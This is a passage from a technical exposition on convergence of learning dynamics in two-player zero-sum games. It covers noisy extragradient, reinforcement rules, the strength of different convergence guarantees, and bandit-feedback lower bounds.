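With the smaller step size $t^{-0.6}$, the exponent in the formula shrinks like $t^{-0.1}$ and $p$ approaches one half in this example, but the regret bound rises to order $t^{0.6}$. The smaller step size helps only against an opponent who is already at equilibrium, since two learners using it could still drive each other away from equilibrium.

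### Extragradient with noisy gradients

The next example does not depend on symmetry or on where the players start. Dropping the limits on $a$ and $b$ in the matching pennies payoff $ab$ gives the game $f(x,y)=xy$, in which each player can choose any real number. Its only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. The gap is infinite everywhere else, because an unrestricted rival can gain without limit, so we have to use the distance from the origin instead.

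If both players simply follow their gradients, they spiral outwards. The extragradient method, the basic form of the two-step method that Juditsky and colleagues analysed, corrects this with a look-ahead. The trial step leads to $x'=x+\gamma y$ and $y'=y-\gamma x$, and the gradients there determine the real step from the starting point. With noise $\xi=(\xi^x,\xi^y)$ in the gradient of the real step, the update is

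$$x_{t+1}=(1-\gamma^2)x_t+\gamma y_t+\gamma\xi^x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\gamma^2)y_t-\gamma x_t+\gamma\xi^y_t .$$

Without noise, squaring and adding gives a squared distance of $(1-\gamma^2)^2+\gamma^2=1-\gamma^2+\gamma^4$ times the old one, because the cross terms cancel. Now let the noise have mean zero, be independent from step to step, and have total variance $\sigma^2$ over both coordinates. It drops out of the expected position $m_t=(\mathbb E[x_t],\mathbb E[y_t])$ but not out of the mean squared distance $D_t=\mathbb E[x_t^2+y_t^2]$:

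$$\|m_{t+1}\|=\sqrt{1-\gamma^2+\gamma^4}\;\|m_t\|,\qquad D_{t+1}=(1-\gamma^2+\gamma^4)D_t+\gamma^2\sigma^2 .$$

For any step size between 0 and 1, the expected position converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast. Setting $D_{t+1}=D_t$ shows that the mean squared distance converges to

$$\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2-\gamma^4}=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2} .$$

When $\gamma=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and the runs start at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the expected position after 1,000 steps is about 0.007 from the equilibrium, but the root-mean-square distance of the runs is 1.005, slightly more than at the start. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in both coordinates, only about 1% of runs are within 0.1 of the equilibrium.

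A smaller step fixes this problem in ordinary minimization. The last column of the table gives the corresponding limit for gradient descent on $z^2/2$ with the same noise.

| Step size $\gamma$ | Steps until the expected position is at 1% of its starting distance | Limit of the mean squared distance | The same limit in minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | $1.33\,\sigma^2$ | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |
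| 0.1 | 926 | $1.01\,\sigma^2$ | $0.053\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.01 | about 92,000 | $1.0001\,\sigma^2$ | $0.005\,\sigma^2$ |

In minimization, each step reduces the squared distance to the solution by a fraction of order $\gamma$ and the noise adds a term of order $\gamma^2$, so the noise matters less as $\gamma$ shrinks. In the game $xy$, the gradients only rotate the strategies around the equilibrium. The look-ahead moves them inward, but it reduces the squared distance by a fraction of order $\gamma^2$, so a smaller step weakens this reduction as much as it weakens the noise.

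Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, proved that no other sequence of step sizes brings the mean squared distance to the equilibrium, $D_t$, to zero either, however small the noise. They add noise to the trial step too, which raises the limit of $D_t$ for a constant step to $\sigma^2(1+\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^2)$. A step with $\gamma<1$ moves $D_t$ towards this limit without crossing it, and a step with $\gamma\ge1$ does not reduce $D_t$ at all. The limit is never below $\sigma^2$, so $D_{t+1}$ is always at least the smaller of $D_t$ and $\sigma^2$. For example, with $\gamma_t=t^{-1/2}$ the expected position still converges to the equilibrium, but $D_t$ tends to $\sigma^2$. If the steps shrink faster, as in their illustration with $\gamma_t=t^{-0.6}$, the total pull towards the equilibrium is finite and even the expected position does not reach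 it.

Their repair is to use two step sizes, $\gamma$ for the trial step and a smaller $\eta$ for the real one. The pull is then of order $\gamma\eta$ and the noise of order $\eta^2$. With noise only in the real step, the mean squared distance tends to

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\gamma-\eta-\gamma^2\eta} ,$$

which is about $0.053\,\sigma^2$ for $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$. If $\eta$ shrinks suitably faster than $\gamma$, the distance goes to zero. Hsieh and colleagues proved that the run itself then converges with probability one, in a class of problems that includes all smooth convex-concave games without constraints. When the gradients are linear, as in $xy$, a constant trial step and a real step of order $1/t$ bring the mean squared distance down at rate $1/t$.

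This guarantee applies to single runs, but it assumes unconstrained strategies and gradient estimates with controlled variance. The original failure concerns only the last iterate, so it does not contradict Juditsky and colleagues' bound on the average of the trial points.

### Cross's rule

Noisy extragradient keeps wandering. Under some rules every run comes to rest, but at the wrong place. Cross's rule is a simple model of reinforcement that grew out of psychological learning theory of the 1950s. After playing action $i$ and receiving a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1, a player updates

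$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha u(1-x_i),\qquad x_j\leftarrow x_j-\alpha u\,x_j\quad(j\ne i).$$

The action just played becomes more likely whatever it earned, but by more if it earned more. To fit matching pennies to the rule, let a win pay 0.75 and a loss 0.25. The row player's probability of heads then changes on average by

$$\mathbb E[\Delta p]=\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

Apart from the factor $\alpha$, this is the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology in which a type spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. It is also the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to this equation in a continuous-time limit. The survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that the convergence holds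 over any fixed finite horizon as the step size $\alpha$ goes to zero and time speeds up by a factor $1/\alpha$.

With a fixed step size and no time limit, however, a player can end up repeating one action forever. Each repetition multiplies the probability of the other action by at most $1-\alpha/4$. The probabilities of switching in each future round therefore have a finite sum as long as the player keeps repeating the action, which leaves a positive probability of never switching again. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the row player shows heads with probability 0.9 against an opponent who always shows tails. The row player loses every time it shows heads, yet it has a 1.6% chance of never trying tails again. With $\alpha=0.01$, that chance is below one in $10^{17}$, so the replicator equation can be a good guide for a very long time.

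In matching pennies under this rule, each player always has an action with probability at least one half, so the chance that both players repeat these actions forever is always above some fixed positive number. This lock-in must therefore eventually happen. Every run converges to a pair of pure strategies, where the gap is 2, while symmetry keeps both expected strategies at one half throughout.

Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, makes the general point that the long-run behaviour of such a process can differ greatly from its finite-time approximation. Biologists know of a similar effect, in which a finite population can end up with a single surviving type even when the deterministic equations lead to a stable mixture (*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, 2011).

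In a large population of learners, the expected strategy describes the population's average behaviour, but two players in a single game have no such population to average over. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) tracks the mean probability of an action among infinitely many Cross learners. This mean moves towards the action with the higher immediate reward, even though each learner stops changing once its own probability reaches 0 or 1.

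### Regularised learning under random shocks

Noise also drives better learners than Cross's rule towards pure strategies, so the effect does not depend on that rule's habit of reinforcing losing actions. In regularised learning, each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and plays the mixture that maximizes the expected total plus a bonus for mixing. Multiplicative weights is the case in which the bonus is entropy.

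Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, studied a continuous-time version in which random shocks continually perturb the scores. They proved that in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time with probability one. Players need not stay there, but each returns close to some pure strategy infinitely often. They also proved that, for most standard regularisers, the process can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium, so its runs do not converge under these regularisers.

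Matching pennies shows where the drift comes from. Without noise, the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ stays constant under multiplicative weights in continuous time. Write

$$H=-\ln\big(16\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\big),$$

which is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit towards the boundary. Now let independent shocks with variance $s^2$ per unit of time hit each player's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The shocks are as likely to push the log-odds up as down. But $H$ is a convex function of the log-odds, so equal pushes in both directions raise it on average:

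$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb E[H]=s^2\,\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big].$$

The right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the corners, where both players use pure strategies. This implies that players who start at the equilibrium take, on average, at most about $11/s^2$ units of time before at least one of them puts 90% probability on a single action. Cauvin and colleagues' general bound on the waiting time is far weaker. For multiplicative weights, it grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the required closeness to a pure strategy, so "finite time" could be very long in other games.

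Their results for zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium are about averages. The mean of $H$ tends to infinity. The mean time to leave any region that stays clear of the boundary is finite, and the mean time to return is infinite, but individual runs may return. They do not prove that runs converge to the boundary. For most standard regularisers, however, they prove that no pair of pure strategies is stable in these games, so the players are likely to keep switching at random between nearly pure strategies rather than lock in as they do under Cross's rule.

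If the shocks are symmetric between heads and tails, the symmetry argument applies here too, and the expected strategies stay at one half. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) extends this work to continuous action sets. It found that noise still causes a persistent outward drift in strongly monotone games, but that the curvature of the payoffs in these games pulls players towards equilibrium and partly offsets the drift.

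### Correlation between the players

In the previous section's example of two coins that always agree, the mean payoff differed from the value of the game although both expected strategies were at equilibrium. In general, the mean payoff at a given round is

$$\mathbb E[x^\top A y]=\mathbb E[x]^\top A\,\mathbb E[y]+\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,y_j),$$

and in matching pennies with expected strategies of one half, this equals $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$.

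Two simple uncoupled rules produce the largest possible covariance. The row player repeats its last action after a win and switches after a loss. The column player repeats its first draw forever. The row player can infer the column player's coin from its own wins and losses, so from round 2 on it shows whatever the column player showed in the round before, and the coins always match. Half of the runs end at (heads, heads) and half at (tails, tails), so the covariance is 1/4 and the row player wins 1 in each of these rounds.

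However, a mean payoff equal to the value of the game does not prove convergence. If both players of matching pennies use the same rule and start at one half, their roles are interchangeable, because exchanging the players and renaming one player's actions gives the same game. This exchange reverses the sign of $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the mean payoff must be zero in every round. Under Cross's rule with equal step sizes, a quarter of the runs end at each of the four pure pairs. The payoff averaged over runs is therefore zero, even though in every run one player eventually wins nearly every round.

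### Pure equilibria

All the zero-sum examples so far have a mixed equilibrium, because errors cannot cancel around a single pure one. An exact identity lies behind this. Let $e$ be the pure strategy that always plays action $k$. For any mixed strategy $x$,

$$\|x-e\|_1=(1-x_k)+\sum_{i\neq k}x_i=2(1-x_k),$$

and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb E\|x_t-e\|_1=2\big(1-\mathbb E[x_{t,k}]\big)=\|\mathbb E[x_t]-e\|_1 .$$

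The mean distance of the runs from $e$ equals the distance of the expected strategy from $e$, so if one tends to zero, the other does too. For example, if the expected strategy puts probability 0.99 on $e$, then at most 10% of runs can put probability 0.9 or less on $e$.

The same holds for the gap, up to a constant. If a zero-sum matrix game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, every other action does worse than the equilibrium action against the opponent's equilibrium action, by some margin $\Delta>0$. The gap of the expected strategies is then at least $\Delta/2$ times the sum of the two players' distances from equilibrium. By the identity, that sum is the same for the expected strategies as for the runs on average, and it is at least as large as the expected gap. Therefore

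$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t)]\le\frac{2}{\Delta}\,\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[x_t],\mathbb E[y_t]).$$

With a margin of 0.5, the expected gap is at most four times the gap of the expected strategies.

Learning can still fail in games with a pure equilibrium, but the failure is then visible in the expected strategy. In *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, Hopkins and Posch (2003) discuss a game in which each player earns 1 more from action U than from action D, whatever the other player does. The average motion of the learners they study always points towards U, but under one of the learning rules, due to Arthur, a player can get stuck on D in some runs.

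In Arthur's rule, each action has a weight, and the player chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. The player adds the payoff to the weight of the action played, then rescales all the weights so that they total $nC$ at round $n$, for some constant $C$. Since D pays 1, a player who keeps playing D tries U with a probability that falls like $n^{-1/C}$. If $C<1$, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the player may never try U again. If this happens in 5% of runs, the expected probability of U cannot rise above 95% in the limit. A rule can therefore move towards the equilibrium on average from every mixed state without its expected strategy converging there.

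Leaving out the rescaling prevents this, because the probability of trying U then falls only like $1/n$, which has an infinite sum. Hopkins and Posch proved that this version, known as the Erev-Roth model, has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. For the same model, Ianni proved that if players have been learning for long enough and are already close to a strict equilibrium, where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, they will converge to it with probability close to one.

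If an equilibrium is mixed but leaves some actions unused, part of the argument still applies. The total probability of the unused actions is never negative, so if its mean tends to zero, it must be small in most runs. For example, if matching pennies has a third action, forfeit, and the row player's expected strategy converges to equilibrium, then the row player rarely forfeits in most runs. But the player may show heads almost all the time in half of the runs and tails almost all the time in the other half.

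## Grades of assurance about one run and their cost in speed

When the expected gap tends to zero, runs cannot settle at opposite corners while their mean stays at the equilibrium. But a small share of runs may still be far from equilibrium at any given round, and a run that is usually close to equilibrium may keep leaving it. Stronger guarantees rule out these failures, but under sampled bandit feedback they come with slower convergence.

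Let $G_t$ be the gap of $(x_t,y_t)$ in the realized run. The table lists the main guarantees about $G_t$, roughly from weakest to strongest. Here $f$ and $B$ are fixed functions that tend to zero as $t$ grows.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected gap | $\mathbb E[G_t]\le f(t)$ |
| $L^p$ bound | $\big(\mathbb E[G_t^p]\big)^{1/p}\le f(t)$ |
| High probability at one round | $\Pr\big(G_t\le B(t,\delta)\big)\ge 1-\delta$, for each $t$ |
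| High probability at all rounds together | $\Pr\big(G_t\le B(t,\delta)\text{ for every }t\big)\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Almost-sure convergence | $\Pr(G_t\to 0)=1$ |

A bound on the expected gap is the $L^p$ bound with $p=1$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the runs with the largest gaps, so a bound for one value of $p$ implies the same bound for every smaller value.

### From a mean to a probability

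Because the gap is at most 2, some of these guarantees are equivalent if we ignore rates. For any threshold $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr(G_t>\varepsilon)\le\frac{\mathbb E[G_t]}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[G_t^p]\le\varepsilon^p+2^p\,\Pr(G_t>\varepsilon).$$

The left inequality is Markov's, and it implies that if the expected gap tends to zero, so does the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$. The right inequality then implies that the $L^p$ norm tends to zero for every $p$. Convergence of the expected gap, convergence in $L^p$ and convergence in probability are therefore equivalent here.

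The rates can differ greatly. Suppose that at some round the gap is 2 in 0.5% of runs and zero in the rest. The expected gap is 0.01, but the $L^2$ norm is 0.14 and the $L^4$ norm is 0.53. In general, an expected gap of order $t^{-1/3}$ ensures only an $L^2$ norm of order $t^{-1/6}$.

Markov's inequality also turns an $L^p$ bound into a bound that holds for most runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most the $L^p$ norm divided by $\delta^{1/p}$. The table shows this bound for an $L^p$ norm of 0.01.

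| $p$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.001$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 (empty) | 10,000 (empty) |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 10 (empty) |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

An expected gap of 0.01 thus gives no information about the worst run in a thousand, since the bound is 10 and the gap cannot exceed 2. A sharper inequality would not help, because in the example above the expected gap is 0.01 and the gap is 2 in five runs out of a thousand.

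In a typical high-probability theorem, the bound grows only like a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which is 2.3 for $\delta=0.1$ and 13.8 for $\delta=10^{-6}$. If a single algorithm satisfies $G_t\le f(t)\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$ for every $\delta$, then integrating over $\delta$ bounds the $L^p$ norm of $G_t$ by a constant times $f(t)$, for every $p$. For example, the $L^2$ norm is at most $\sqrt2 f(t)$.

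This step fails if the user has to choose $\delta$ in advance. The log-barrier algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues (2026) takes $\delta$ as an input that sets the strength of its regularisation, so each value of $\delta$ gives a different algorithm. For each of these algorithms, the theorem gives no guarantee for a share $\delta$ of the runs. If the gap stays at 2 in those runs, the expected gap never falls below $2\delta$. By contrast, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses parameters that depend only on the round number. Its bound, of order $t^{-1/8}$ up to logarithms, holds for every $\delta$ at once.

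### From one round to all rounds

A bound that holds with high probability at each round may still fail at some round in every run. Suppose the gap at round $t$ is 2 with probability $1/t$, independently of the other rounds, and zero otherwise. The expected gap is $2/t$, which is smaller than any bandit algorithm can guarantee. But the probability that a run has no bad round between $T+1$ and $2T$ is

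$$\prod_{t=T+1}^{2T}\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)=\frac{T}{2T}=\frac12 .$$

However long the players have been learning, half of the runs have another bad round before the elapsed time doubles. With probability one, a run has infinitely many bad rounds.

If the probability of a bad round is $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of ever seeing one after round $T$ is only $1/(T+1)$. The difference is that the probabilities $1/t^2$ have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma makes this general. Suppose that

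$$\Pr(G_t>b_t)\le\delta_t,\qquad b_t\to0,\qquad \sum_t\delta_t<\infty .$$

The sum of the $\delta_t$ bounds the mean number of rounds at which the gap exceeds $b_t$. Because this mean is finite, there are only finitely many such rounds with probability one. After the last of them, the gap never exceeds $b_t$, and the run converges. This argument holds however the rounds depend on one another.

The same sum gives a guarantee for all rounds together, because the probability of even one violation is at most $\sum_t\delta_t$. With a logarithmic bound, this weakens the guaranteed rate only slightly. For example, setting $\delta_t=\delta/(2t^2)$ keeps the sum below $\delta$. For $\delta=0.001$, the logarithm at the millionth round is then about 35, compared with about 7 if every round used $\delta$. This makes the bound five times as large but leaves the exponent of $t$ unchanged.

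An algorithm that takes the failure probability as an input needs such a schedule in its design. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, divides play into phases numbered $k=0,1,2,\dots$, each meant to halve the gap. Phase $k$ is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/2^{k+1}$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$.

An $L^p$ bound may be too weak for this argument. If the $L^p$ norm of the gap is of order $t^{-a}$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ by a constant times $t^{-ap}$. The sum of these bounds over $t$ is finite only if $ap>1$. An $L^2$ rate of $t^{-1/4}$ gives $ap=1/2$, so it does not imply that any run converges. The same rate would be enough if it held in $L^p$ for some $p>4$.

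Almost-sure convergence does not by itself give a rate. Suppose the gap is 2 up to some random round and zero afterwards, and that this round is later than $t$ with probability $1/(1+\ln t)$. Every run converges, but after a million rounds about 7% of runs still have a gap of 2. Almost-sure convergence does imply that for every $\delta$, some bound that tends to zero holds at all rounds with probability $1-\delta$, but that bound may shrink extremely slowly.

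An all-rounds theorem implies almost-sure convergence if it holds for every $\delta$ with the same algorithm. Zhang lists the 2023 bound of Cai and colleagues among those that hold at all rounds simultaneously, so a run of their algorithm converges with probability at least $1-C\delta$ for a constant $C$ and every $\delta$. That probability is therefore one.

### Anytime and fixed-horizon guarantees

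All the conditions in the first table apply at every round. Some theorems instead bound the gap only at a round $T$ that is fixed in advance and used to tune the algorithm. Cai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that players can meet such a guarantee trivially by running any no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and playing its average strategies at round $T$.

With sampled bandit feedback, the strategy pair at round $T$ then has a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. But the players may have been highly exploitable in every earlier round. A fixed-horizon guarantee can therefore be no stronger than convergence of the average.

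The usual way to remove a fixed horizon is the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. This works well for regret. For the last iterate, it gives a guarantee at the end of each block, at rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, but the guarantee is then lost because each restart sends the players back to their initial strategies. Cai and colleagues found a similar gap in an earlier proof for gradient feedback, whose claimed rate of $1/T$, up to logarithms, holds only at some rounds.

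For a given technique, an anytime guarantee can be slower than one for a known horizon. Cai and colleagues describe methods for gradient feedback that add a regularisation term to the game. If the players tune this term to a known horizon $T$, the gap at the last round is of order $\ln T/T$. If they shrink it over time, the known bound holds at every round but is only of order $t^{-1/4}$. Hait and colleagues cite several other methods that avoid this loss and reach a rate of $1/t$ with gradient feedback.

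An anytime bound also limits how much the players could have gained in total by deviating. The sum of the gaps over all rounds equals the two players' dynamic regret, which compares each player with the best reply in each round. If the gap is at most $t^{-1/4}$ at every round, the sum over a million rounds is at most about 42,000, or 0.042 per round. A bound for round $T$ alone limits only the last term of the sum.

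### Simultaneous Explore or Exploit

A simple anytime algorithm from *The Harder Path*, by Fiegel and colleagues, shows how an $L^p$ guarantee can coexist with runs that never settle. In most rounds, the players use the best strategies they have found so far. Occasionally they both switch to Exp3-IX, a learning algorithm that needs to play worse strategies. Exp3-IX is a version of Exp3 that divides payoffs by slightly more than the probability of the drawn action to keep its payoff estimates from becoming too large.

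The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before play starts, both players receive the same random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They also agree on exploration probabilities $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ and compute the running sums $s_t=\pi_1+\dots+\pi_t$.
2. At round $t$, they explore if the step from $s_{t-1}+u$ to $s_t+u$ reaches a new whole number. Otherwise they exploit.
3. When they explore, each player uses the current strategy of its own copy of Exp3-IX and updates it with the payoff received.
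4. When they exploit, each player uses the average of the strategies its copy has played so far, and discards the payoff.

The random shift $u$ makes the probability of exploring at round $t$ exactly $\pi_t$. The players need to share $u$ because each copy of Exp3-IX must learn against the other copy. If one player explored while the other exploited, the payoffs in the two regret sums would no longer cancel.

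By round $t$, each copy has learned from about $s_t$ rounds, so the gap of its average is of order $s_t^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms. In exploration rounds the gap may be as large as possible. The expected gap is therefore of order

$$\pi_t+s_t^{-1/2}.$$

With $\pi_t=t^{-c}$, the sum $s_t$ grows like $t^{1-c}$, and the two terms balance at $c=1/3$. The expected gap is then of order $t^{-1/3}$. For the $L^2$ norm, the mean squares $\pi_t$ and $1/s_t$ balance at $c=1/2$, which gives a norm of order $t^{-1/4}$. In general, $\pi_t=t^{-p/(2+p)}$ gives an $L^p$ rate of $t^{-1/(2+p)}$ for $p$ between 0 and 2.

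Players who aim to reduce the expected gap explore about 15,000 times in the first million rounds, and by the end of those rounds they explore once every 100 rounds. Players who aim to reduce the $L^2$ norm of the gap explore about 2,000 times, and once every 1,000 rounds by the end. They explore less because squaring gives more weight to a few large gaps.

The constants in the theorem are large. With two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the explicit bound on the expected gap takes more than 40 billion rounds to fall below 1, the largest possible gap.

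For every value of $u$, the exploration rounds become rarer but never stop. In those rounds the players use the current strategies of Exp3-IX, and a regret bound does not guarantee that these are near equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not ensure that the strategies in any single run converge. Choosing exploration probabilities with a finite sum would not solve the problem, because the players would then explore only finitely often and stop learning.

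Almost every run does satisfy a weaker condition, that the mean of the gaps over all rounds so far tends to zero. The parameters of Exp3-IX do not depend on $\delta$, so the Borel–Cantelli argument applies to its averages, and the gap in exploitation rounds tends to zero with probability one. The share of exploration rounds also tends to zero, so the mean gap does too. Hait and colleagues call this condition random-iterate convergence and reserve "best-iterate" for convergence of the smallest gap so far. Cai and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, use "best-iterate" for convergence of the mean.

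Fiegel and colleagues do not recommend the algorithm for practical use. Players who share a random number are not truly uncoupled. They must also compute average strategies at almost every round, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid, and the exploitation rounds serve only to satisfy the guarantee.

### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve on these exponents if the players do not see each other's actions. For every $p$ between 0 and 2, Fiegel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep the $L^p$ norm of the gap below

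$$\frac{4^{-1/p}}{118}\,t^{-1/(2+p)}$$

in all games with two actions per player, even if it only has to do so at late rounds. For $p=1$ the constant is about 0.002. The bound also applies to players who share a random number, so it covers Simultaneous Explore or Exploit.

The proof uses a family of games in which the row player receives either 1 or 0. Written for a row player who maximizes, the probabilities of receiving 1 are:

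| | Column action 1 | Column action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row action 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row action 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is small and may be positive or negative. The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture in all of these games, but the row player's depends on $\varepsilon$. The row player should use action 1 with probability 0.59 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and with probability 0.43 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$. A row player who does not know the sign of $\varepsilon$ has to choose a probability on one side of one half, which leaves a gap of at least $|\varepsilon|/2$ in one of the two games.

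Suppose the column player uses action 1 with probability $1/2+h_t$. The row player's actions then have mean payoffs of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{h_t}{3}-2h_t\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12-\tfrac{h_t}{3}.$$

When the column player is at equilibrium ($h_t=0$), both actions give a payoff of 1/2 whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, so the row player cannot learn what it needs to know about $\varepsilon$ from its payoffs. When the column player is close to equilibrium, $\varepsilon$ changes the payoff by only $2h_t\varepsilon$.

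To tell apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by $\Delta$, one needs about $1/\Delta^2$ tosses. By round $T$, the row player can therefore learn the sign of $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E[h_t^2]$$

is at least of order 1. But a convergence guarantee limits $h_t$. In the game with $\varepsilon=0$, the gap is at least $|h_t|/3$, so an $L^p$ rate of $t^{-a}$ keeps $\mathbb E|h_t|^p$ to the order of $t^{-ap}$. For $p\le2$, $h_t^2$ is at most $|h_t|^p$, and the sum is at most of order $T^{1-ap}$.

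A guarantee of order $T^{-a}$ requires the row player to learn the sign when $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-a}$. The best possible exponent therefore solves

$$\varepsilon^2\,T^{1-ap}\approx1\quad\text{with}\quad\varepsilon=T^{-a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a+ap=1,\quad a=\frac{1}{2+p}.$$

This gives an exponent of 1/3 for the expected gap and 1/4 for the $L^2$ norm. If the column player is free to deviate, $h_t$ can stay at 1/2, the condition becomes $\varepsilon^2T\approx1$, and the exponent rises to 1/2. Averages over rounds achieve this rate because the players need not be near equilibrium while they learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average, a million for the expected gap, and 100 million for the $L^2$ norm.

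The argument requires that the row player does not see the column player's actions. A row player who sees them can isolate the rounds in which both players used action 1, where the mean payoff is $2/3-\varepsilon$. This mean depends on $\varepsilon$ even if the column player mixes evenly. For games with $d$ actions per player, Hait and colleagues used observed actions to obtain a bound of order $d^2t^{-1/2}$ that holds with high probability at all rounds simultaneously. Zhang reduced it to $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors.

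### Why papers cite both one third and one quarter

Maiti and colleagues cite the lower bound as $T^{-1/3}$, whereas the 2026 paper by Fiegel and colleagues cites it as $t^{-1/4}$. Both rates come from the same theorem, which gives the first for $p=1$ and the second for $p=2$. The 2025 abstract by Fiegel and colleagues gives only $T^{-1/4}$. Hait and colleagues report $T^{-1/3}$ as the best rate in expectation and $T^{-1/4}$ as the best rate with high probability.

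The exponents differ because rare, large deviations reveal more information than constant, small ones with the same mean. A column player who always deviates by 0.01 reveals information in proportion to $h_t^2=0.0001$ per round. One who deviates by 1/2 in 2% of rounds has the same mean deviation, but the mean of $h_t^2$ is 0.005, fifty times as much. Simultaneous Explore or Exploit uses such rare, large deviations. With the $L^2$ norm the advantage disappears, because that norm depends on the mean square of the deviation, which also determines the information revealed.

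A guarantee that covers all rounds at once rules out such bursts in the runs where it holds. If $|h_t|$ is at most of order $t^{-a}$ throughout a run, the row player gets information of order $\varepsilon^2T^{1-2a}$, and the same calculation gives $a=1/4$. The 2026 algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. For a single-round guarantee, 1/4 is also the limit if the bound grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks, because such a bound implies an $L^2$ bound at the same rate.

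Without that condition on $\delta$, the single-round guarantee can be faster. Suppose the players choose $\delta$ in advance and explore with constant probability $\delta/2$. At any given round they exploit with probability $1-\delta/2$, and their averages are based on about $\delta t/2$ rounds of learning. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is of order $1/\sqrt{\delta t}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for fixed $\delta$. But the expected gap may never fall below the order of $\delta$, and the players keep exploring in a constant share of rounds in every run. A rate "with high probability" is therefore hard to interpret unless the theorem also gives the dependence on $\delta$ and specifies whether the guarantee covers one round or all rounds.

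The lower bound of $t^{-1/4}$ still applies for $p$ above 2, because the $L^p$ norm grows with $p$. Fiegel and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that $t^{-1/4}$ is the optimal rate there too.

### The expected strategy escapes the lower bound

Fiegel and colleagues state their theorem for the $L^p$ norm of the gap. Judging from the proof, the theorem does not extend to the gap of the expected strategies, because the proof requires the mean of $h_t^2$ to be small, and an expected-strategy guarantee bounds only the mean of $h_t$.

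Suppose the column player tosses a coin before the first round to choose between action 1 and action 2, then plays that action in every round. The mean of $h_t$ is zero, so the column player's expected strategy is exactly at equilibrium. But $h_t$ is 1/2 in every round or −1/2 in every round, so the row player can learn $\varepsilon$ as fast as against any fixed opponent. The row player can tell which way the coin fell from the payoffs of row action 2, which do not depend on $\varepsilon$. If the column player tossed a new coin in every round, the row player would face an even mixture and learn nothing, so the choice has to persist for some time to be informative.

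A simple construction shows that the exponents really do differ. Let both players run Exp3-IX, and at each round $t$ let them restart it together with probability $1/t$, using shared random numbers. Let $k$ be the number of rounds since the last restart, counting the current one. At round $t$, $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $t$. This is true at round 1. If it is true at round $t$, then at round $t+1$ the players restart with probability $1/(t+1)$, and each larger value of $k$ has probability

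$$\frac1t\cdot\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac1{t+1}.$$

The restarts do not depend on the payoffs, so the expected strategy at round $t$ is the mean of the expected strategies of Exp3-IX over its first $t$ rounds. This mean is the expected average iterate of an uninterrupted copy, and its gap is of order $t^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms. The guarantee holds at every round, and the players do not see each other's actions. An expected-strategy guarantee can therefore have a faster rate than any expected-gap guarantee under the same conditions. The restarts do not improve the individual runs, since the players always use the current strategy of a no-regret learner.

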